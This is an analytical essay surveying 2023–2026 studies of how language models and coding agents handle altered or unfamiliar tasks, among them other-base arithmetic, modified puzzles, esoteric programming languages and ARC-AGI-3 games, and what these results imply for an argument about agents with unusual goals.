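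People were right 92% of the time when an event would change an object's state in the expected way, but 79% when a small edit meant it no longer would. For changes of position, their accuracy fell from 88% to 70%. These drops of 13 and 18 points are similar to GPT-4's 16-point drop on logic problems with false premises. Irrelevant details also affected people's accuracy, which was 64% when they reasoned about who is north of a city and 58% when they reasoned about who is north of a painting.

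Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of 70 people some of the same problems twice, and the participants tended to repeat their mistakes and even justify them. Some of the problems are arguably a little unfair, because a reader may reasonably assume that a story would mention the stove only if it had something to do with the soup, although that assumption is itself a habit that comes from ordinary stories.

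Overall, people got 71% right, GPT-5.2 got 87% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. Google's gemma-4-12b, a small model that got 61%, made the errors most similar to people's. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. It is unclear from these averages whether the two strongest models dropped less than people on the altered versions. But a model can be more accurate than people on a test designed so that familiar associations lead to wrong answers.

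People's competence also depends on familiarity, sometimes heavily, but people have pursued some very unusual goals with great success, usually with plenty of time, tools and practice. This weakens the argument from altered tasks to unusual goals more at step 5 than at step 3.

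## Altered problems given to reasoning models

Wu and colleagues' 2023 tests included no reasoning models. Reasoning at length was enough for o1 to score about the same on shift ciphers with common and rare shifts. Whether it closes the gap between familiar and altered versions of other tasks depends on the kind of errors a model makes.

In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100. A model that answers 89 has solved the familiar base-10 problem instead, which is a reversion. A model that answers 80 has correctly carried at nine but did not add the carry to the next column, which is a slip. More reasoning should reduce slips, because a model can find them by checking its work. It reduces reversions only if the model notices the changed base, since a model that has misread the question can check its base-10 sum and find no error.

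The difference between slipping and reverting matters for unusual goals. An agent that slips still pursues its unusual goal, only less efficiently, as step 5 of the argument predicts, while one that reverts has gone back to the ordinary goal. A paperclip maximiser that kept reverting to making a profit would behave much like a normal manufacturer.

Accuracy scores don't separate reversions from slips, so we also have to look at the wrong answers. Most of the models tested below are small or have newer replacements, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

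### Arithmetic in other bases

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. Four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained on its output. The others were two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion weights. Each model attempted 50 problems for each base, operation and length from one to ten digits, with 32 attempts per problem. The prompt stated the rule, including carrying at seven in base 7.

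In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once in its 32 attempts, even with ten-digit numbers. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems were still unsolved after 32 attempts. These two figures differ in both base and operation, so the difference between them isn't a default-counterfactual gap. Results for single models are more informative:

| Distilled model (weights) | Base-7 task | Solved on first attempt (%) | Solved within 32 attempts (%) |
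|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3-digit addition | 8 | 98 |
| 7 billion | 4-digit multiplication | 0 | 26 |
| 14 billion | 6-digit multiplication | 14 | 84 |
| 1.5 billion | Multiplication, 7 digits or more | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that the smallest model didn't always revert to base 10. A model that always added in base 10 would be right only when no column reached seven. If the digits are random, that happens in 28 of 49 cases for each of the last two columns, and in 15 of 36 for the first, where the digits can't be zero. So about 28/49 × 28/49 × 15/36, or 14%, of three-digit sums have the same answer in both bases, and extra attempts wouldn't raise that figure. The smallest model reached 98%, so it must have carried at seven in at least one attempt at nearly every sum that required it, which means it could follow the altered rule but did so very unreliably.

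Base-7 multiplication shouldn't be inherently harder than decimal multiplication, since the times table is smaller and a seven-digit number in base 7 is always less than a million in decimal. But some of the failures may have come from the token limit. Liu and colleagues cut off every attempt at 10,240 tokens, and attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391. In at least one combination of model, task and length, the average equaled the limit, so practically every attempt ran out of tokens. A higher limit might have prevented these failures, which were neither reversions nor slips.

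Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, examined what distilled models write when they add incorrectly in bases other than 10. They used the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues, and one question was 66 + 50 in base 7. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 added the right column to get 6. It added the left column to get eleven, which it correctly split into one seven and a remainder of four. These steps give the right answer, 146, but the model answered 116, the base-10 sum.

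This error is hard to classify. It looks like a slip, because the model followed the change and did the altered arithmetic correctly, but its final answer was the one for the familiar version. A model can evidently revert to the familiar version at the last step of a chain of thought as well as at the first.

The researchers then made the same model begin its reasoning with the word "Okay". This time it solved the problem twice, once by converting to base 10 and back and once directly in base 7, and got 146 both times. Starting with "Okay" raised accuracy on such sums by up to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these models learned from two styles of text, one direct and one full of checks and second thoughts, and that the opening word tends to determine which style follows. By default the models used the direct style on base arithmetic when they needed the one with checks, so a good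 part of the gap came from stopping too soon.

In another case, the checking style led to a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Greece, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters answered Athens when its reasoning began with "The", but when its reasoning began with "Okay", it deliberated for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki.

Larger models had less trouble with number bases by 2025, although the evidence is weaker than it appears. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, wrote small puzzles in which unknown symbols stand for the digits of a number. They made two versions for each base from 4 to 19 except 10. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 28 and GPT-3.5 solved 14. But puzzles of this type may not require the solver to use the base. In one published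 example, A B is 51, A C is 57 and D B is 41, and the solver must find D C. Replacing B with C adds 6, so the answer is 47 in any base.

The same researchers found a much larger effect when they varied whether they wrote out a puzzle's arithmetic. They used ten problems about number words in real languages, taken from competitions for school students. Number words usually leave their arithmetic implicit. For example, "twenty-three" means 20 + 3 but has no word for "plus". o1-mini almost always solved the problems when the researchers wrote out the plus and multiplication signs, but it often failed when they left the signs out or replaced them with unfamiliar symbols. Telling o1-mini which language a puzzle came from helped more than telling it that number words can contain hidden operations, so some of its success may have come from memory. The results suggest that good models by then had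 little trouble with a stated change of base but still had difficulty working out an unstated rule.

### Changes that are easy to miss

Models should revert to the familiar version of a problem more often when the change is a single phrase in a well-known puzzle than when the prompt states the change openly, as it does for a base-7 sum. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a test built from such puzzles. It contains 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. In one pair, the original problem asks when two cars will meet if they set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

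These are the scores on the text problems, in percent, averaged over five attempts:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with a note to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on | 81.9 | 23.8 | 27.2 |
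| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking off | 73.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |

Scores were 56 points lower on the altered problems for o1 and 64 points lower for DeepSeek-R1. Extended thinking improved scores on the original problems but made almost no difference on the altered ones, as we would expect if the errors came mainly from reverting to the original problems. If a model assumes the cars are approaching each other, working longer from that assumption won't reveal the mistake.

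Some of these errors could arise because a model treats the altered phrase as a typing mistake and answers the question the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a note that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning. The note raised o1's score by 11 points and DeepSeek-R1's by fewer than 4, so assumed typing mistakes explain only part of the drop. The note also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording and, for instance, refused to judge whether a game was fair without a definition of "fair".

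The drop is larger partly because the researchers chose original problems that leading models could already solve. They also required every altered problem to need a completely different solution. The altered problems therefore test whether a model detects that a learned method no longer applies. They can't show whether the method carries over to new conditions, so they aren't counterfactual variants in the sense of Wu and colleagues. In 32 of the text problems, the altered version has no solution, and many models, including DeepSeek-R1, identified fewer than 10% of these cases as unsolvable. People who have sat many exams might also assume that a question has an answer, and people made similar mistakes on the problem about soup that wasn't on the stove.

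Later models did better than GPT-3 on theory-of-mind stories with small alterations. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In the standard test, one character moves an object while another is away, and the model must say where the second character will look for it. The right answer is the old place, because that character doesn't know about the move. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 passed such tests but failed after changes that seem trivial to people.

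For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories with the same kinds of changes, so that the stories couldn't have been in the models' training data. They gave one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half a point for a near miss. On ten of the stories, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with thinking on and 7 with it off. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5.

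One error Claude made without thinking was a clear reversion. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it, then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, which would be right in the usual story, where someone else fills the box. When the researchers asked why, Claude pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself and corrected its answer.

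Thinking didn't help Claude on the other four stories, in which the moved object stays in plain sight, either in a transparent container or on top of something. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu should see it when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude listed the events correctly, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini also scored zero on all four stories, and GPT-5 scored one out of four.

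De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes seem trivial only to someone who can picture the scene, and that working them out from words takes many steps. They may be right, but the label in Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Claude recognised the familiar story and stopped looking for differences. The intended answer is slightly debatable, because Adu might well glance at the chest first.

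Thinking helped with these stories but not with RoR-Bench, for at least two possible reasons. The models tested on the stories were mostly newer. Most of the stories also state a fact that contradicts the familiar answer, such as that Jake packed the box, and a model that goes through the events one by one will come across it. With only 14 stories, we can't determine which reason matters more.

### Stated changes and longer chains of steps

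Models do very well when the prompt states the change and the work is short. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty shootout in which two teams take five shots each. The prompt gives the rules and a commentary, and the model has to say who won. Each version changes one part of the game. In one, the teams earn ice cream instead of points, which changes the wording. In another, they score by missing the net, which changes a rule. In a third, the lowest score wins, which changes the objective, although the model only judges the match.

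The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 14 models, first with the plain prompt and then with three solved examples. Each figure comes from 100 matches.

| Model and prompt | Ordinary | Ice cream | Misses score | Lowest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples | 98 | 91 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
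| GPT-4.1 mini, examples | 96 | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, plain | 94 | 95 | 89 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, examples | 83 | 80 | 67 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 27B, plain | 81 | 87 | 48 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B, examples | 37 | 50 | 7 | 47 |

The two reasoning models in the test, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, made no mistakes in any version with the plain prompt. This shows that a reasoning model can handle a stated change in the rules or the objective without losing accuracy, but the task is so easy that the result shows little about harder ones.

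Counting misses instead of hits, or letting the lowest score win, reverses the winner unless the match is a tie. If hits and misses are equally likely, about a quarter of matches are ties (252 in 1,024). So a model that reverted every time would still score about 25%, and Gemma's 48% with the plain prompt is roughly what we'd expect if it reverted often but not always. GPT-4.1 mini counted perfectly in every version except "lowest wins", so its 22 errors there were probably reversions too. Albright and colleagues are more cautious about the errors in general. They measured the uncertainty of six models from OpenAI and Google and found that it was often higher for wrong answers. They think this is compatible with mistakes made by chance.

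Solved examples usually lowered accuracy, whereas they had removed most of GPT-4's gap in base-9 addition. One reason may be that, for this prompt, the researchers took both the examples and the question to be solved from the half of the questions that the fewest models had got right. Harder questions could explain some of the drop in the weaker models, but they can hardly explain the drop in DeepSeek-R1, which had made no mistakes with the plain prompt. Examples also raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 78% to 98% when the lowest score won.

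A stated change costs more when a model has to carry it through several steps. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models tables from a football database and asked questions about players, clubs and countries. In the altered database they had swapped or shifted many facts, such as capitals, stadiums and birth dates, and the prompt told the models to use only the tables. There were 214 questions for each database. The easiest needed one row of one table, the next group needed facts joined from several tables, and the hardest also needed operations such as ordering transfers by date or counting. These are the default-counterfactual gaps in percentage points for the four best models:

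| Model | One table | Several tables | Several tables and further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |

Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on remembered facts as the questions get harder. The results support this for all four models when questions go from one table to several, but not at the next step in difficulty, because GPT-5.4-Mini was the only one of the study's ten models whose gap grew at both steps. Even its increase from 10.1 to 18.9 points could easily be chance, since it reflects 8 questions out of 79 compared with 14 out of 74.

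Both kinds of failure seem to occur here. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini got 17 of 74 wrong even with the true facts in the tables, and those errors can't be reversions. It got 14 more wrong with the altered facts. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations for answers that had changed and found that many cited real-world knowledge instead of the table. But they haven't yet counted how many errors match the original database, which would be the best test.

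Memory may widen the gap by raising the default score as well as lowering the altered one. When the tables contain true facts, a model that loses its place can still give the right answer from memory. Tables about invented players and countries would separate these effects. The prompt also called for a short answer with a brief explanation and no step-by-step work, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with longer reasoning.

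This pattern is more worrying than the shootout results for an agent with an unusual goal. Someone reading one altered fact from a table has it in front of them, but an agent on a long project could revert at many steps to what is usually true or usually wanted.

### Planning puzzles with disguised names

The gap between original and altered problems narrows most clearly in planning problems where only the names change. In Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with misleading action names, there is little risk that a model will go wrong by reverting to the familiar problem. If it doesn't recognise the puzzle, it has no familiar problem to revert to, and if it does, it can translate the names and solve the original. The remaining difficulty is planning without helpful words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) includes a version that removes even the misleading hints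 by using labels such as "act3" for stacking a block, and the prompt doesn't mention the renaming.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports the best recent result, on four sets of planning problems that include Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised puzzle about deliveries. Gemini-3-flash, working alone, solved an average of 97%. Its scores on the four sets had a standard deviation of 1 point, so its score on Mystery Blocksworld can't have been much below 95%. The older Gemini-2.5-flash averaged 74.7% and GPT-5-mini 76.6%, and their scores varied much more between the sets.

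Progress isn't uniform across companies, however. On the same problems, GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in the researchers' system of planning agents, where it solved every problem in three of the four sets and more than 90% of those in the fourth. Similarly, GPT-4 could solve altered letter puzzles once it had code.

Newer models quickly became less affected by renaming, as results on the wider set of 360 planning tasks from Corrêa and colleagues show. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of those disguised with new names. GPT-5 solved 74% as many disguised tasks as ordinary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94% as many. Comparing gaps in percentage points can be misleading, because GPT-4.1's gap was less than 6 points while GPT-5's was about 15.

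Gemini 3.1 Pro needed substantially more reasoning tokens to do this on the disguised tasks, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Similarly, o1 had used more tokens on rare ciphers that it decoded just as accurately as common ones. On these tasks, the difference between familiar and altered versions used to be mostly in accuracy, but it is increasingly in the number of tokens used, which is what step 5 is about. Training on altered tasks might also reduce the extra token use, since the new names don't make the plans any longer.

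## Unfamiliar programming languages and games without instructions

Unlike new names, which don't lengthen a plan, an unfamiliar programming language can make a program much longer, because the programmer has to carry out the same method with different tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested language models on 80 short programming problems, all of which the best models could solve in Python. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five deliberately strange languages tested.

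### Eighty problems in five strange languages

Programmers call such languages esoteric, and people mostly invent them as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and its programs work by moving along a row of memory cells and changing one cell at a time. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, so a program looks blank. Unlambda programs consist of functions applied to other functions, and a Shakespeare program is written as dialogue in a play. Each language can express any computation that Python can.

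The languages are also rare. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra add that developers have little reason to train models on languages with no commercial use.

There are 20 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, ranging from adding two numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. The prompt always included the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for its problem. The researchers tried five set-ups on each of five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The simplest set-up gave the model only the documentation, and another added three solved examples. The other three gave it at most five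 rounds of feedback, showing its program's actual output and any error messages.

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, did best. With feedback, it solved nine of the 80 problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any of the languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace. The three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, whereas 16 examples had removed most of GPT-4's gap in base-9 addition.

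The 89-point difference from Python can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because these languages are also hard to use. Brainfuck, for example, is laborious even for someone who knows it well. To add 3 and 4 in Python and print the result, we write `print(3 + 4)`. In Brainfuck, the addition alone is `+++>++++<[->+<]`. The first three plus signs put a 3 in the first cell, `>` moves to the next cell, and four plus signs put a 4 there. After `<` moves back, the part in brackets repeatedly takes 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second, until the first is empty and the second holds 7. To print the 7, the program has to add 48, because computers store the character "7" as the number 55. Printing 12 is much harder, since the program has to split it into two digits and Brainfuck has no command for division.

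Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the benchmark's construction makes it hard, and in their main text they call the exotic syntax a more important cause of low accuracy than the shortage of training text. But in an appendix they argue that the shortage matters most. They point out that AI systems had already reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found new mathematical results, so difficulty alone doesn't explain single-digit accuracy. They add that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python, and that in a different test with steadily deeper problems, accuracy fell gradually instead of collapsing.

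This reply mostly misses the objection that these languages turn easy problems into long and fiddly ones. Few people doubt that the models can solve hard problems. Rust is a closer comparison, but it has named variables, functions and a print command, so it doesn't cause the same trouble. The researchers concede that they can't prove the cause. Proving it would require inventing small languages with equally complex syntax and varying how much of each a model saw in training.

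The GitHub counts don't fit the explanation very well either. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra still put Whitespace among the scarcer languages when they analyse GPT-5.4's errors. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran but often gave the wrong output, while 70 to 100% of its programs in the other three languages failed before they could start. Having to produce a long string of invisible characters may explain the failures in Whitespace at least as well as rarity does.

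### Agents that could run code

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents on the same problems, this time with ordinary programming tools (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). Each agent consisted of a language model and a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and feedback. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

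For each language, an agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse its files from earlier problems. It could run its programs any number of times before submitting one. It had three submissions per problem, and the only feedback on each was how many of the six hidden tests it passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For comparison, the last column shows scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test in which models fix real bugs in public Python projects.

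| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
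| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, including all 80 in Whitespace, where it had solved none in the earlier study. The languages were just as rare as before, so rarity alone can't have caused the earlier failures. Better conditions didn't help every model, though. Kimi K2.5, also in both studies, still solved very few problems outside Whitespace.

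The agents' scores on ordinary Python projects were all within 7 points of each other, but their averages in the unfamiliar languages differed by as much as 88 points. So an agent's competence on familiar work was a poor guide to its competence on unfamiliar work. If competence depends partly on familiarity, as step 3 of the argument claims, the dependence is evidently much stronger in some models than in others.

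### Programs that write programs

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. For example, computers store the letter H as the number 72, so a Brainfuck program can print it with 72 plus signs and a full stop. An agent can easily lose count when typing them, but the Python expression `"+" * 72 + "."` always produces the right number. In a longer program, the Python code can give the memory cells names such as "total" and "carry" and calculate how many steps apart they are, so the agent doesn't have to keep track.

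Nobody had suggested this to the agents. On one of the easiest Brainfuck problems, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six.

To find out how much the strategy mattered, the researchers forbade it in one experiment and changed the language of the generator in another. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

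| Agent | Generator in Python | In JavaScript | In Rust | No generator allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

Scores also fell sharply in Befunge-98 when the agents couldn't use a generator. But even without one, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with five in the earlier study. So about a third of its 74-problem improvement came with only free use of an interpreter, more attempts and a place to keep its work, while the rest needed metaprogramming.

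The researchers next tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. They first gave the agents written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test everything locally. They then added a small Python library, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's work, with functions for tasks such as assigning memory cells and printing decimal numbers. The library contained no solved problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With library |
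|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice hardly helped any agent, but the library brought Sonnet 4.6 up to Opus 4.6's score in Brainfuck and above it in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mid-level agents mainly lacked the ability to build the code their ideas required, rather than the ideas themselves. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the code even when it was supplied. More runs of the interpreter helped Opus 4.6 but not Haiku 4.5.

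### Adaptation or translation

Sharma and colleagues see these results as evidence that strong agents can adapt to an unfamiliar language by building a working model of it. A generator works only if it follows the rules of Brainfuck exactly, so an agent that writes one has to understand those rules and find its own mistakes. Results were also similar whether the generator was written in Python, JavaScript or Rust.

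A sceptic could argue that the agents did well by avoiding the unfamiliar language. They turned each problem into ordinary programming, and without that option they solved only about a third of the problems. That approach may also have been familiar, since people have long written programs that translate ordinary code into Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the models' training data, and they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models.

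Webb and colleagues had the same disagreement with Lewis and Mitchell over GPT-4's use of code on altered letter puzzles. In both cases, the results suggest that the network's own skill still depends heavily on familiar forms. But translating a task into a familiar form is a legitimate way to be competent at it. Very few human programmers can write a long program in the machine code that a processor runs. They write in a language that suits people and let a compiler translate it, and we still say they can program computers.

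How often an agent has to do the work of translation matters more for the argument about unusual goals. Opus 4.6 solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6, and Sharma and colleagues explain that once it had found a reusable strategy, each further problem took fewer tokens. The library then gave a weaker agent most of the benefit without the work. Unfamiliarity added work mainly at the start rather than on every task, as in the earlier invented example, where an agent mastered one kind of unfamiliar subtask after ten attempts.

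The languages had fixed, public rules, and the agents could see at once what a program did by running it in an interpreter. An agent with a strange goal might lack these advantages.

### Games with no stated rules or goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, from March 2026, made up of 135 small games without written rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The model therefore has to work out the goal, whereas in a game with an altered goal, such as tic-tac-toe where completing a row loses, the player knows the goal from the start.

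The designers wanted the games to depend only on things that nearly everyone understands, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue aims. They used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything like an existing video game. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one where the player learns how the game works, and the later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private and harder, and the foundation uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test companies' models.

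To set a human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, without instructions or practice. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. To score a model on a level, the foundation divides the baseline by the number of actions the model took and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

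The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of ten people could finish each game. The average tester would have scored much lower, about 48% on the public games, according to an estimate from recorded play in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

In March 2026, the best models scored close to zero on puzzle games without instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1%. Untrained people usually finished a game in under ten minutes. GPT-5.4 did far better in the programming language Brainfuck, where it solved 79 of the 80 problems when it had an interpreter to experiment with.

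Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. With the second harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. Even 62.7% is probably higher than the average person would score, since the average person scored about 48% on easier games.

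Once the strongest models had figured out how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people did, or better. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in efficiency, since even a model able to finish these games might need many more actions than a person to explore them. The result is some evidence against step 5 of the argument, that a model pursues unfamiliar objectives inefficiently, although efficiency here is measured by the number of actions, not the amount of thinking.

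GPT-6 Astra also invented its own shorthand for the games. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. As with the Python generators for Brainfuck, the model turned an unfamiliar task into something like code. But the shorthand was only text, and the model reached 99.9% without a tool for running programs.

When models can run code, they use it in these games too. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize (2026) describes a small open model that won a prize for the best open entry up to the end of June. The model played every game by writing and running Python.

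### The dispute over harnesses

The same model can score 63% or nearly 100% depending on the software around it, called a harness, and people disagree about which score to believe. The ARC Prize Foundation originally wanted no special harnesses on its official leaderboard. It argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with each new kind of task, and that a score achieved with a clever harness mostly reflects the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

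The foundation had some evidence that a harness can work on the games its designers had in mind and fail on others. Such a harness is little help in judging how general a model's skill is. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the others. In a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1%. In another game, the score was 0 with or without it.

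In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize searched the models' recorded reasoning for the causes of their failures. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and blamed the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out again what it had been thinking.

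The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that it used the same set-up for every company to make the comparison fair.

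Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, ARC Prize has reported scores from both harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write in its visible replies. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
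|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Provider Adapter, the model did almost as well with no private reasoning as with a lot. With the standard harness, it did better with none than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

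*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly criticised news reports for comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison, on the standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol also had preserved reasoning and summaries when it scored 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. The harness can't account for the rest of the difference, so most of the difference must come from the model.

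In August, NVIDIA (2026) made a claim similar to Constantin's, but presented it as an achievement. It reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and concluded that good system design can produce top performance without a better model. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the designers had learned from the games. The foundation has released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

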